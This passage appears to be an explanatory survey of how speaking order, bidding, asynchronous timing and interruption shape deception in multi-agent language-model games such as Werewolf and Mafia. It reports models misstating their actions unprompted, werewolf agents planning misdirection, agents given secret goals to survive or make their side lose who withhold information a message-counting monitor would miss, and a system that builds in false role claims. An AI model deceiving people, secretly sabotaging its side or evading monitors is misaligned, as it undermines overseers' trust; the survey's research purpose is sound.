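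None of these experiments measured whether order makes a model lie more. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested this with simple games of cheap talk, in which messages are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs. The model chose an action and sent the other player a message about its choice, with no instruction to deceive. The message came before the other player's choice in one version and after it in the other, when a lie could no longer change the outcome.

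Eleven of 18 models misstated their action significantly more often when the message came first. Taylor and Bergen had preregistered this prediction, and the p-value was below 0.001 for nine of the 11. The models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and the change in order also changed the incentive to lie. A test that lets agents speak only after the important decisions could therefore record little lying from a model that would lie if it could speak earlier.

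### How an informational cascade starts

An informational cascade can begin even when everyone is honest and reasons well. Suppose urn A holds two red balls and one blue, and urn B holds one red and two blue. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin. Each person in turn privately draws a ball from it, puts it back, and announces which urn they think it is. Everyone hears the earlier announcements but sees only their own ball.

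1. The first person draws red. The chance of urn A is now 2/3, so she says A, and everyone can work out that her ball was red.
2. The second person also draws red. Two red balls make the odds 4 to 1 in favour of A, and he says A too. Had he drawn blue, the evidence would have been even, and by convention he would have gone with his own ball.
3. The third person draws blue. This halves the odds from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, which still favours A, so she says A despite her ball.
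4. The fourth person knows that the third would have said A with either ball and so learns nothing from her. He faces the same 4 to 1 odds and says A as well, as does everyone after him.

*Steering the Herd* (2025), a paper on social learning among language-model agents, states the condition generally. Let q be the accuracy of a private signal and b the probability of one of the two possibilities given the public evidence. An announcement reveals the speaker's signal only while b lies between 1 − q and q. Here q is 2/3, and two matching announcements push b to 4/5, which is above q, so the group stops learning.

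The first two people both draw the misleading colour with probability 1/9 and the correct one with probability 4/9, so one in five cascades is wrong, however many people follow.

A liar can exploit this. The table applies the same rules to a group of eleven that decides by majority vote. The liar always names the wrong urn, and nobody suspects it. Once a cascade has begun, the others ignore a lone dissenter.

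| How the eleven announce | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| All at once, everyone honest | 12% |
| All at once, one liar | 21% |
| In turn, everyone honest | 20% |
| In turn, liar speaks first | 47% |
| In turn, liar speaks last | 21% |

The same lie does far more damage when the first speaker tells it than when the last speaker does. But in real hidden-role games, an early accuser also draws attention, and in Huang and Xiao's games first speakers were more likely to be voted out.

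### Cascades among people

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) ran the urn game with groups of six students and paid them for correct predictions. In the version with mirror-image urns, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds where earlier announcements made one possible. Some cascades settled on the wrong urn, as the theory predicts.

Later work suggested that people are less prone to follow others. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments and found that participants followed others too seldom. Most kept to their own signal even when going against it would have earned them more. On average they gave it up only when the odds against it exceeded 2 to 1. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, used longer sequences and found that cascades repeatedly collapsed and formed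 again, switching from the wrong answer to the right one more often than the reverse. People who trust their own signal too much give the group new information, even when doing so lowers their own earnings.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, studied estimates instead of choices. They put 144 students in groups of twelve and asked them six factual questions about Switzerland. Students estimated each answer five times in a row. In one condition they saw the group's average, in another they saw every individual estimate, and in a third they saw neither. When students saw information about others' answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become more accurate.

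The participants in this experiment answered at the same time within each round, but from the second round on they had already read each other's earlier answers. Simultaneous broadcast therefore keeps answers independent only in the first round.

Two later papers qualify the pessimistic reading. Farrell (2011) reanalysed the data and showed that individuals' estimates tended to improve even though the group's did not. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found in an experiment with 1,360 people that the group's average also improved when everyone was equally connected. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group drifted towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate. A first speaker whom everyone hears has a similar influence on the group.

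### From people to models

Later speakers see earlier statements in groups of people and in groups of programs, so cascades can form in either, but people and programs may differ in how strongly they react. Hashemi and colleagues modelled their song experiment on Music Lab, a 2006 study by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs, with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. The similar design allows a rough comparison between people and 13 language models.

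When the models saw counts of earlier recommendations, their choices moved on average about nine times as far from their independent choices as people's had. When the songs were also sorted by popularity, the models' choices moved about four times as far. In 15 of the 16 human groups that saw download counts, later choices matched the songs' own appeal better than earlier ones did. Among the models, the match sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and the average change was near zero when the songs were sorted.

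The comparison isn't controlled, because people listened to music and downloaded it, while the models read lyrics and recommended songs. The gap also depends on the model. GPT-5 came close to the human figure when the songs were sorted, and models that scored higher on a general index of ability tended to herd less.

Some causes of human conformity apply poorly to agents. A junior employee may agree with a manager to protect their reputation, but an agent that starts each game afresh has little reputation to protect beyond that game. People also tire of long lists. In the song experiments, list position affected people's choices much more than it affected those of most models, so some apparent herding among people may come from not reading to the end.

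Models have a different weakness. They tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, and a prompt can change how much. In the debates, telling the stronger agent to be less agreeable when it spoke last raised its influence by 9.6 points, nearly half of what it lost by not speaking first. Telling it to be more agreeable lowered its influence by another 11.1 points. An order effect measured with one system prompt may therefore be smaller or larger with another.

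The human experiments also had no liars. Everyone in the urn game earned money by being right, so following others was usually sensible. In a hidden-role game, the statement that starts a cascade may come from someone who wants the group to fail. The human results help explain how copying spreads, but we can't use them to predict how often a model will deceive.

### What a random order fixes

Many tests randomise speaking order. *Among Them* (2025), a persuasion test based on the game Among Us, draws a new order every round. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a collection of 22 social games, shuffles the seats in every game. Over enough games, no model gets better positions than another, which makes comparisons between models fairer.

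Order still affects every game, however, and the published figure is an average over positions. The mafia's overall win rate in Costa and Vicente's games was 35.4%, but it ranged from 28.3% to 41.5% depending on who spoke last. A developer whose agent will always speak last, for instance to sum up a discussion, needs the figure for that position. Similarly, in the urn example, the group is wrong 29% of the time on average if the liar's place is random, but the risk for individual places ranges from 21% to 47%.

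Randomising the speaking order doesn't make the speakers independent either, because the others still hear whoever goes first. When all eleven people in the urn game are honest, shuffling them leaves the error rate at 20%, and it falls to 12% only when they commit at the same time. Huang and Xiao's program also randomised the speaking order, yet the groups that took turns still did worse than those that broadcast.

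To isolate the effects of speaking position, researchers have to record the order and vary it independently of everything else. CalBench's tasks balanced who spoke first but tied the second and third positions to particular seats, so Zou and colleagues could only compare the first speaker with the rest.

In some games, players influence the speaking order as part of their strategy. In the version of Werewolf used in *Helmsman of the Masses?* (Du and Zhang, 2024), the players elect a sheriff, who decides whether the neighbour on the left or the right speaks first. A werewolf elected sheriff can use that power to help its own side. Making the choice at random would make the test tidier but remove one way to manipulate the group.

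## Letting agents choose when to speak

In a game with fixed turns, a player who hasn't spoken yet is only waiting for its turn. Language models sometimes miss this. Du and Zhang had eight students play Werewolf with the model GLM-3, and the students reported that it made mistakes such as accusing player 6 of staying silent before player 6's turn.

Accusing a player of being quiet would be reasonable in a chat where anyone can write at any moment, because silence there is usually a choice that others can draw conclusions from. A werewolf can also deceive by saying nothing while two villagers who wrongly suspect each other vote one another out. Fixed turns would force the werewolf to make a statement, which might be a lie. Honest players such as Seers also hold back, so researchers can't count all silence as deception.

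### Bidding for the next turn

Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024), in *Werewolf Arena*, gave each day's debate eight turns and had every player bid for each one. The prompt attaches a meaning to each bid:

- 0: the player would rather observe and listen.
- 1: it has some general thoughts.
- 2: it has something critical and specific to add.
- 3: it urgently needs to speak next.
- 4: somebody has addressed it directly and it must respond.

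The highest bidder speaks. If several players tie, a random draw favours those the previous speaker mentioned. The draw picks someone even if everybody bids 0, so the group can't fall silent. Bidding divides a fixed amount of talk among the players, and a player can stay quiet only while others take the turns.

In one of their games, the Seer exposed a werewolf called Ginger. She and her partner Jackson both bid 4 to speak in her defence, while everyone else bid 0 or 2. A researcher reading the bids could have picked out both werewolves before either spoke. With fixed turns, the researcher would have seen Jackson's eagerness to help only by reading his private reasoning. The tie-break favours the accused, so the partner tends to speak second and can build on the defence, as Hugo did for Bob in Foaster's game.

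At the start of the debates, most bids were 0. Players whom the last speaker had mentioned bid 4 about 40% of the time throughout the debates. By bidding 4, they were practically following the label for that bid, so a high bid after an accusation is poor evidence of guilt.

An agent that listens first risks speaking too late to influence the decision. Bailis and colleagues polled the players after every statement, without letting the polls affect the game, and found that a majority had on average settled on a suspect between the second and fifth statements. A werewolf who waits until the sixth turn has heard nearly everything, but the majority may already have chosen a suspect.

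Players can bid 4 every time without penalty. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues kept this rule in *Even More Deception* (2026), which ran the same system with newer models. Agarwal and colleagues changed it in WOLF, where bids run from 0 to 10. A higher bid improves a player's chance of speaking early, but a player who often overbids loses influence later, which penalizes faking urgency. A werewolf who answers every accusation may therefore have less say as the vote approaches, but so may an honest Seer under attack. Agarwal and colleagues did not compare games with and without the penalty, so its effect on deception is unknown.

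Three studies used similar bidding rules in eight-player games with two werewolves, a Seer and a Doctor, but their results were very different. In WOLF, the werewolves won 70 of 100 games, the villagers won 10, and the other 20 had no declared winner. In the games of Fauchard and colleagues where everyone pursued their normal goal, the villagers won about 71%. Most of the models that Bailis and colleagues tested were balanced when they played against themselves, but each played only five such games, so balanced means that each side won two or three. The studies used different models, and Fauchard and colleagues left out normal games in which the Seer or Doctor died on the first night. Leaving these out helped the villagers. It is therefore hard to predict how well deceivers will do in a test just from knowing that it used bidding.

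### A scheduler and a generator

Eckhaus and colleagues removed turns. Their Mafia-playing agent, which runs on Llama 3.1 8B, has a scheduler and a generator. The scheduler reads the timestamped chat and chooses whether to wait or send a message, and the generator writes the message. The program then posts it after a typing delay.

The scheduler's prompt changes during the game depending on how much the agent has talked. With n players left, an equal share of the messages is 1/n. If the agent has sent less than that, the prompt encourages it to be as talkative as the others. If it has sent more, the prompt tells it not to flood the discussion. For example, if eight players remain and the chat has 40 messages, an equal share is five, so an agent that has sent four gets the first prompt and one that has sent six gets the second.

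The agent played 21 games with 64 people, who each took part in 2.25 games on average. It sent 4.28 messages per day of play, compared with 4.54 for a human player. The talkativeness rule steers the agent towards a similar count, so the match is weak evidence that the model can judge when to speak as a person would. The agent's messages were longer, averaging 10.7 words compared with 4.2 for human players. Because the delay was one second per word, the agent's average message was delayed by almost eleven seconds while the other players kept writing.

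Eckhaus and colleagues report that the agent won about as often as the humans did, both as a mafia member and as an ordinary player. But each game had only one agent, and usually two mafia members among about eight players. If roles were assigned at random, the agent was in the mafia only five or six times, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference in win rates.

After each game, the human players guessed who the agent was, and 59.6% guessed correctly. Random guessing among the six or seven other players would be right only about 15% of the time, so people recognised the agent about four times as often as chance, although Eckhaus and colleagues take the result as a sign that people struggled to detect it. People may have recognised the agent by something other than its timing. Once they knew which player it was, they rated its timing at 3.19 out of 5 and its overall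 similarity to a human at 2.63. A simple classifier could also tell the agent's messages from human ones almost perfectly by their content.

Every game used the same format, so these results don't show that asynchrony changes deception. Eckhaus and colleagues suggest a comparison with an agent that speaks after every n new messages, which would imitate turns, but leave it to future work. They also measured wins rather than lies. The talkativeness rule applies to both sides, so a mafia agent that would otherwise say nothing all day receives a prompt telling it to make itself heard. The experiment therefore could not show whether the model goes quiet when it has something to hide.

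### Scoring thoughts before speaking

A scheduler that decides before the generator has written anything can't judge whether the message is worth sending. Eckhaus and colleagues proposed drafting first and deciding afterwards. Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What to Say*, followed this suggestion with a Werewolf agent that runs on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. It works in five steps:

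1. A new message, or ten seconds without one, starts the process.
2. The program looks up strategy notes and earlier thoughts that relate to the latest message.
3. The model writes one quick reaction and three more considered thoughts. Each is a short plan for a message, such as asking a player to explain a vote or falsely claiming a role.
4. The model scores each thought from 1.0 to 5.0. It considers whether the thought fits the conversation and the moment, whether it helps the agent's side, and whether it risks a contradiction or leaks a secret.
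5. The model judges whose turn it is to speak. If someone has addressed the agent, it answers with its best thought, whatever the score. If the floor is open, it speaks only if its best considered thought scores at least 4.0. If the others are waiting for a particular player to answer, the threshold rises to 4.3.

When no considered thought scores high enough, the program sometimes lets the agent say its quick reaction to prevent long silences. Tanaka and colleagues call 4.3 the interruption threshold, but the agent interrupts only by speaking before the player who was supposed to answer, never by cutting off a message.

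One of their example games illustrates the thresholds. Three players remained, including George, a werewolf. Mei had claimed to be the Seer and correctly accused him, but the group had voted her out. After a pause, the model gave 4.4 to the idea of asking Mio, a villager, to explain again why she had believed Mei. This was above the 4.0 threshold, so George asked. Mio then asked George for his own reasons. His best thought, which scored 4.2, was to attack the basis of Mei's accusation. That score was too low for speaking out of turn, but he used the thought because Mio had addressed him. Agarwal and colleagues would probably classify George's question to Mio as misdirection, because it drew attention away from the accusation against him without stating anything false.

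The three designs differ in what the agent knows when it decides to speak:

| | Bidding (Bailis and colleagues) | Scheduler (Eckhaus and colleagues) | Scored thoughts (Tanaka and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's decision | How much it wants the next turn | Wait or send | Whether a planned message is worth sending now |
| Has it planned the message? | No | No | Yes, in outline |
| Main pressure to speak | A mention in the previous turn | Having sent less than an equal share | A direct question |
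| Limit on talk | Eight turns a day for the whole group | Length of the day | Four messages a day per player |
| Can everyone stay silent? | No | Yes | Yes, for a while |

The four-message limit comes from the contest for which Tanaka and colleagues built the agent. Their program reserves the last message of each day for announcing a vote. The Seer also reports its findings at the start of the day without going through the scores, so the model can freely time at most two of its messages.

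The researchers also built one important lie into the system. The game includes a Possessed player, a human character who secretly works for the werewolf. When the agent has this role, the program adds an instruction to claim falsely to be the Seer, and weights it so heavily that the agent almost always retrieves it. A count of such claims would therefore be a poor measure of the model's own readiness to lie.

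To test the design, Tanaka and colleagues compared it with a simpler agent that also judged whose turn it was but did not score thoughts. The simpler agent always answered when someone addressed it, spoke with 30% probability when the floor was open, and normally kept quiet when another player was due to answer. Ten people watched replays of 60 five-player games in Japanese, 30 from each system, and rated the conversation on seven-point scales.

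The scored-thoughts system had higher average ratings on all six scales, including 3.9 versus 3.3 for the timing of speech and silence. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.121, for how engaged the players seemed. When asked which system felt more natural, four people chose the simpler one, three chose the new one and three saw no difference. With so few raters, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

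The most common complaint about the new system was that players ignored questions, "even when it was their chance to clear suspicion," as one rater put it. Tanaka and colleagues think slow processing was the cause, because the agent made five model calls before it could speak, while the agent in the simpler system made two. The agent's rules required it to answer direct questions, but its replies probably came too late. Raters of the simpler system complained more about long silences and uneven pacing.

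Tanaka and colleagues also state that their comparison doesn't separate timing from content. Writing several thoughts and picking the best one changes what an agent says as well as when it says it, and raters found the new system's arguments more substantial. The researchers suggest holding the content fixed and changing only the timing. The raters judged the quality of the conversation rather than whether the lies succeeded, so even a clear result would have provided little evidence about deception.

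### Talk and silence as signs of guilt

If players choose how much to say, the others can use the amount as a clue. In the games of Eckhaus and colleagues, the group most often voted out the player who had sent the most messages that day. This could be because talkative players seem suspicious, or because accused players have more to answer and so send more messages. In Werewolf Arena, players who had been mentioned often bid the maximum to speak, which shows how strong the second effect can be. Counting only messages sent before the first accusation could help separate the two explanations, but Eckhaus and colleagues did not report this count.

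Werewolf Arena gives a similar hint about talkative deceivers. In ten games between GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4's werewolves spoke 3.13 times a day and Gemini's 1.75 times. These must be combined figures for the two werewolves, because adding the opposing villagers' turns brings each total to eight. GPT-4's werewolves therefore took about 39% of the turns and Gemini's about 22%. If every player spoke equally often, two werewolves would take 29% of the turns with seven players left and 40% with five. Gemini's werewolves were thus unusually quiet, while GPT-4's may have spoken only as often as everyone else.

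Gemini's villagers found GPT-4's long, indirect statements suspicious, and Bailis and colleagues think that speaking more often gave GPT-4's werewolves away. But one model played all the villagers and the other played all the werewolves, and both models seemed to notice the difference in style. A villager could therefore identify the werewolves by their style without detecting any lies. Bailis and colleagues also caution that ten games per pair may be too few for reliable results.

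Villagers acted on 67% of correct accusations by GPT-4 Seers and 91% of those by GPT-4o Seers. Bailis and colleagues credit timing, since both models tended to wait longer than the Gemini models before revealing what they knew. However, Gemini Pro's Seers usually spoke out in the first round, and villagers acted on 75% of their correct accusations. Waiting longer therefore doesn't by itself explain which Seers were believed, and each percentage is based on only a few accusations.

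Silence can be suspicious too, and the way a test records suspicion affects how long this lasts. In WOLF, each observer updates its suspicion D of a player after every statement, using a new rating s between 0 and 1:

D(new) = 0.7 · s + 0.3 · D(old)

Suppose an observer's suspicion starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.78 after it rates a hesitant answer at 0.9. If the player then makes a convincing statement that the observer rates at 0.3, suspicion falls to about 0.44. If the player says nothing more, suspicion stays at 0.78, because the formula responds to statements, not to elapsed time. A player who gives a bad answer is therefore worse off staying silent afterwards than speaking convincingly. This penalty comes from the scoring rule and doesn't measure how suspicious the underlying model would find the silence.

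WOLF also has some evidence on players who speak but hold something back. Observers rated statements whose speakers admitted an omission 61.9% suspicious on average, compared with 51.7% for fabrications. In their discussion, Agarwal and colleagues conclude the opposite, that omissions are harder to detect. Their table contains only 28 fabrications, and even statements marked as honest averaged 57.1%, so the observers' suspicion was a poor guide to either kind of lying.

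Fauchard and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether a hidden goal changes how often an agent speaks. They gave one player in each game a secret instruction, either to care only about its own survival or to make its own side lose. They tested four models, including Qwen 3.5 27B and GPT-5 mini, in four roles, with 30 games for each combination of model, role and goal. How often the player spoke was not consistently linked to its goal, and the differences that did appear depended on the model and the role.

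The players' disclosures changed more. Seers with their normal goal revealed their role or a finding in about 53% of their statements, compared with 37% for Seers told only to survive. For Doctors, the share fell from 44% to 34%. Fauchard and colleagues counted these disclosures by searching for typical phrases, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages. The selfish players kept talking but held back more of what their side needed to know, which a monitor that only counted messages would have missed. Their caution did not significantly improve their survival.

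In their private reasoning, the models planned around silence, both their own and other players'. After another player called out its silence, one werewolf decided to join in so that it would not look like a quiet suspect. It planned to echo the group's caution while casting doubt on the players leading the discussion. Another werewolf planned to press a quiet player to speak, to help move suspicion away from its partner. These are selected examples, so they show that such reasoning occurs but not how common it is.

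Some silences have technical causes. Tanaka and colleagues' agents probably missed questions because of slow processing. In the Werewolf environment of *Game Arena* (2026), a platform where language models compete in games, the program forfeits a model's turn if the model repeatedly fails to produce readable output. The rules always allow players to give up a turn, so a software failure can look like a decision to stay silent. If the player is a werewolf under accusation, an analyst might mistake a formatting error for evasion.

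### Model games and human games

One experiment seems to show that agents in an asynchronous chat deceive better than people. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) ran 35 Mafia games in which ten GPT-4o agents, two of them mafia, chose when to write. They adapted the scheduler and generator of Eckhaus and colleagues but left out any instruction to talk more or less. They compared these games with 28 text-based games between people, taken from an existing collection.

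Kao and colleagues then gave the transcripts to GPT-4 Turbo, with the players' roles removed, and asked it to name the two mafia members. They treated everything the mafia said as deceptive and measured the quality of the deception by GPT-4 Turbo's failures to identify them. It named at least one mafia member in 52.27% of the model transcripts and 58.62% of the human ones, and both members in 8.09% of the model transcripts and 12.64% of the human ones.

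Each game appears several times in these figures because the detector read it up to the end of day 1, then up to the end of day 2, and so on.

| Transcript up to | Model games with at least one mafia member found | Human games with at least one mafia member found |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
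| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| All | 58 of 111 (52%) | 51 of 87 (59%) |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

The difference of about six percentage points could easily be due to chance. Even if all the transcripts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 8 points in favour of the human deceivers to 20 points in favour of the models. The transcripts repeat the same games, so the true uncertainty is larger. Random guessing also does slightly better on the human games because they had fewer players on average, which accounts for about 2.5 of the six points. On day 4 the order reverses, although few games lasted that long.

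The transcripts also differed in length. An average model game had 268.63 messages of 109.98 words each, or about 29,500 words, while an average human game had 72.5 messages of 5.93 words each, or about 430. The detector therefore had to find the mafia in roughly 69 times as much text. The extra text might hide clues or supply more of them, and the comparison can't show which. People who type a few words at a time also leave different traces in the text than a model that writes a long paragraph, even if neither is lying.

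Kao and colleagues considered whether the long transcripts overwhelmed the detector. They argue against this because accuracy rose as the detector read more days. But later days also bring new votes and deaths, which are useful evidence in games of any length, so accuracy could rise from day to day and still be lower than it would have been with shorter messages. They could have tested this by limiting the agents to human-length messages or by having the detector read shortened versions of the same games.

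The models' chat was also much faster than a human one. Their games lasted about three in-game days each, so the agents wrote roughly 9,300 words per day, and each day lasted two and a half minutes. Ten people typing without pause at one word per second, the speed that Eckhaus and colleagues assumed, would write 1,500 words in that time. This speed changes what it means to choose when to speak. An agent that can post a hundred words almost at once can answer every accusation at length before anyone else responds, whereas a human who starts typing a denial gives the others time to write.

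The humans and the GPT-4o agents could both write when they wanted, so the format of their games was roughly the same. Kao and colleagues ran no games in which GPT-4o agents took turns, so their result can't show whether choosing when to speak made the agents better or worse at deceiving, even if the difference from humans were real.

### A contest with both formats

The AIWolfDial contest of 2026 comes closer to the missing comparison. This international competition for programs that play Werewolf in natural language has two tracks. In the turn-based track, an agent speaks when the organisers' server prompts it. Tanaka and colleagues explain that every surviving agent gets one opportunity to speak in each round, in random order. In the anytime track, agents receive each other's messages as they arrive and speak when they like, up to four times in each day's ten-minute conversation.

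Both tracks include a five-player game with two villagers, a Seer, a Possessed player and one werewolf. The turn-based track also has a nine-player game with two werewolves, who can whisper to each other at night. The anytime track has no nine-player game, so it has no partners who know each other from the start. The Possessed player is on the werewolf's side but cannot coordinate with it in secret. Even a full set of results could therefore show how free timing affects a lone werewolf, but not how it affects two werewolves who can plan together.

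The organisers scheduled two rounds of online matches, in July and August 2026, and a workshop in Utrecht in October. No published results appear to compare the tracks. Win rates alone would be hard to interpret, because teams can enter different programs in each track and face different opponents. An agent that must ration four messages also has a different task from one that speaks whenever the server calls on it. The total amount of talk may differ too.

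The contest's other scores would not fill the gap. Human judges and a language model rate how natural and consistent the agents are, but the rules allow lies and contradictions that serve an agent's role. A werewolf can score well by lying convincingly or by saying very little, and the ratings don't show which it did. The match logs could be more useful. If a team ran the same program in the five-player game of both tracks, researchers could count its false role claims and check how often it left an accusation unanswered.

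## Interruption and time to prepare a lie

In the Werewolf games described so far, messages arrived whole, even when agents chose when to speak and even though Tanaka and colleagues' system had an interruption threshold. A liar could finish every statement and rarely had to reply at once.

In human conversation, a listener can object halfway through a story, and a long pause before a simple answer looks odd. Researchers have recently let language models interrupt each other, and psychologists have long measured how quickly people lie. Most of this work did not measure deception by models, so claims about how interruption or time pressure affects a model's lies are largely inferences.

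### Stopping a message partway

*Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) describes a method that lets a listening model interrupt a speaker partway through a message. The speaker sends its text in chunks of 16 tokens, or about a dozen English words. After each chunk, the listener outputs yes or no to indicate whether to interrupt. It receives the next chunk if it outputs no; otherwise, the speaker stops generating and the listener replies to the text received so far.

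Cutting a message short can cost more than it saves, because the listener may have to ask for what it missed. The researchers therefore judge an interruption by its effect on the whole conversation:

change in cost = − (tokens cut from this message) + (expected later tokens after the interruption) − (expected later tokens without it)

An interruption is worthwhile if it reduces the total number of tokens without lowering the expected success at the task. Suppose a message would be 80 tokens long and the listener stops it after 32, which saves 48. If the listener then needs an extra question and answer totalling 70 tokens, the interruption has added 22 tokens overall and counts as a mistake.

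To teach models this rule, the researchers branched conversations at every chunk boundary. They ran each branch to the end with random later interruptions, then averaged the tokens used and the success achieved. They used these averages to label each boundary yes or no, and fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models on the labels, calling the result HandRaiser.

They tested it on three tasks. In the first, one agent describes a word for another to guess. In the second, three agents arrange meetings. In the third, a moderator listens to two debaters and picks the correct answer. The table gives the average tokens per conversation and the success rate when the listener was the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

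| Format | Word guessing | Meeting scheduling | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole messages | 346 tokens, 74% | 1,361 tokens, 27% | 1,531 tokens, 52% |
| Whole messages, speakers asked to be concise | 277 tokens, 75% | 1,155 tokens, 26% | 829 tokens, 52% |
| Untrained listener may interrupt | 461 tokens, 50% | 1,778 tokens, 20% | 1,690 tokens, 54% |
| HandRaiser | 262 tokens, 74% | 1,042 tokens, 31% | 782 tokens, 58% |

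HandRaiser saved an average of 32.2% across the three tasks, which is the paper's headline figure. Asking the speakers to be concise saved about 27% by the same calculation, so interruption saved only about 5 percentage points more than a simple instruction did.

Untrained models interrupted too early. In the meeting task, they interrupted after the first chunk 87.6% of the time, although a typical message had about 3.8 chunks. With the larger listener, Llama 3.1 70B, interrupting lengthened the average conversation from 11.5 messages to 15. The researchers attribute the early interruptions to overconfidence. When they asked GPT-4o to rate its own understanding after each chunk, it mostly chose "good" or "fully" even when its guess at the word was wrong. Current models are much more capable than all of these and may be better at waiting.

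The debate task comes closest to deception because one debater had to defend an incorrect answer. But the researchers recorded only which side the moderator chose, and did not check whether the debater knew its claims were false. The small moderator was also barely better than guessing, choosing the correct side 52% of the time with whole messages. HandRaiser's 58% is higher, but the results varied enough between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

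### Interruptions among mistaken debaters

*Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate* (Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interruption stops errors from spreading. Three copies of Llama 3.1 8B discussed each of 1,000 multiple-choice questions for 500 tokens of public talk, and the majority answer counted as the group's. Each debate began with a mix of right and wrong answers that the model had produced by answering the question several times.

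In the interruptible format, the program writes a speaker's whole message but reveals only one sentence per turn. After each sentence, the other two agents choose to listen or interrupt and rate their urgency from 0 to 9. The most urgent interrupter takes over, and the program discards the unrevealed sentences. If nobody wants to speak, the turn passes in silence. The two comparison formats use whole messages, one with a fixed speaking order and one in which the most urgent agent speaks next.

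| Starting position | Fixed order | Most urgent speaks next | Interruptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents wrong, one right | 37.2% | 43.7% | 49.5% |
| One agent wrong, two right | 68.7% | 73.8% | 79.2% |

The fixed order did badly partly because an agent with a wrong answer always spoke first. The format in which the most urgent agent spoke next is a fairer comparison, and the interruptible debates were 5 to 6 points more accurate than debates in that format.

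Interruption may not have caused this gain, because the format also revealed messages one sentence at a time and allowed silence. In debates that began with two wrong agents, 15.2% of interruptions moved a listener from a wrong answer to the right one, and 7.1% did the reverse. The rates for uninterrupted messages were similar, at 14.3% and 6.5%. If interruptions caused most of the gain, the difference in corrected errors should have been larger.

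Interruptions were more useful early in a debate. Up to about 200 tokens, agents who interrupted with the right answer were usually more likely to win someone over than those who interrupted with a wrong one. Between 300 and 349 tokens, those with wrong answers were more persuasive. Late interruptions leave less room for a reply, much like the last turn in Costa and Vicente's Mafia games.

The agents in these debates were mistaken rather than lying, which affects what interruption can do. An agent that wrongly believes an answer may give it up when someone points out the error, whereas a werewolf already knows its claim is false and will look for another way to defend it. The prompt also told agents to treat disagreement with the majority as a reason for urgency. That helps a lone agent who is right, but it would help a lone liar just as much in a hidden-role game.

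### Interruption in live speech

Text systems only approximate interruption, because the speaker pauses while the listener decides whether to interrupt. Full-duplex voice agents listen and speak at the same time. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, on 278 customer service tasks such as exchanging a product or changing a flight. The test program divides the conversation into 200-millisecond steps, and both sides send and receive sound in each one. The simulated customer can interrupt the agent, and the rest of the agent's speech is then lost.

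The voice agents completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear sound and no interruptions, compared with 85% for GPT-5 working in text with reasoning. With background noise, varied accents and interruptions, they completed 26% to 38%. Accents lowered completion the most overall, so the drop can't be used to estimate the harm from interruption.

Ray and colleagues' recordings show a problem that a voice version of Mafia would have. In one conversation, the customer interrupted and the agent stopped talking, but then said nothing for five seconds. Later the customer broke in to say yes, and the agent kept talking. The study did not measure deception, and its agents had no reason to deceive anyone. In a game with a hidden liar, however, other players could easily take the silence for a guilty pause and the talking over for an attempt to dodge a question. A researcher would need to know how often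 the same agent makes these errors when it has nothing to hide.

### What an interruption could do to a lie

Suppose a werewolf claims to be the Doctor and begins to list the players it protected. The real Doctor can object as soon as it hears the claim, before the werewolf adds details that make the story convincing. The werewolf then has to defend an unfinished story and may contradict something it has already said. If players could only send whole messages, the group would have received the claim and its supporting details together.

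Interruption can hurt honest players in the same way. A Seer might admit that it voted to save a player who later turned out to be a werewolf, then try to explain that it had not yet checked that player's role when it voted. If someone interrupts before the explanation, the group hears only the damaging admission. A werewolf could deliberately interrupt at that point.

Which effect is larger depends partly on how long listeners wait before interrupting. The untrained models that interrupted after about a dozen words would often have cut the speaker off before either the contradiction or the explanation. If a test let such models interrupt, detection accuracy might fall because the listeners heard less, and a researcher could mistake the drop for better lying.

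A listener who suspects a lie may also do better to let the speaker continue, because a liar has to keep each new statement consistent with the earlier ones. HandRaiser's rule could account for this if "success" meant identifying the liar, since an interruption that led to more wrong verdicts would then have a negative payoff. However, the training covered cooperative tasks and a debate with openly opposed sides, so it doesn't show how well the rule works against a hidden liar.

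Interruption also changes what a lie rate counts. If an agent plans five sentences, the fourth of them false, and a listener stops it after the second, the transcript contains no lie. A true statement can also look like a lie if it is cut off. An agent that means to write "I never spoke to Bob before the second day" will seem to deny ever speaking to him if its message stops at "Bob". This could happen with HandRaiser, whose chunks end after 16 tokens, even mid-sentence. It is less likely in the debates of Kimura and colleagues, whose program reveals full sentences. That program also writes the whole message in advance, so a researcher could compare the lies an agent planned with the ones it delivered. HandRaiser's speakers stop generating when a listener interrupts, so there is no unsent text to examine.

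### When lying is harder than telling the truth

The second missing pressure is having to answer at once. In interpersonal deception theory, which Buller and Burgoon set out in 1996, a lie is part of a conversation in which both people keep adjusting to each other. The theory's first proposition is that the setting affects how liars and listeners think and behave, especially how interactive the medium is and how demanding the conversation is.

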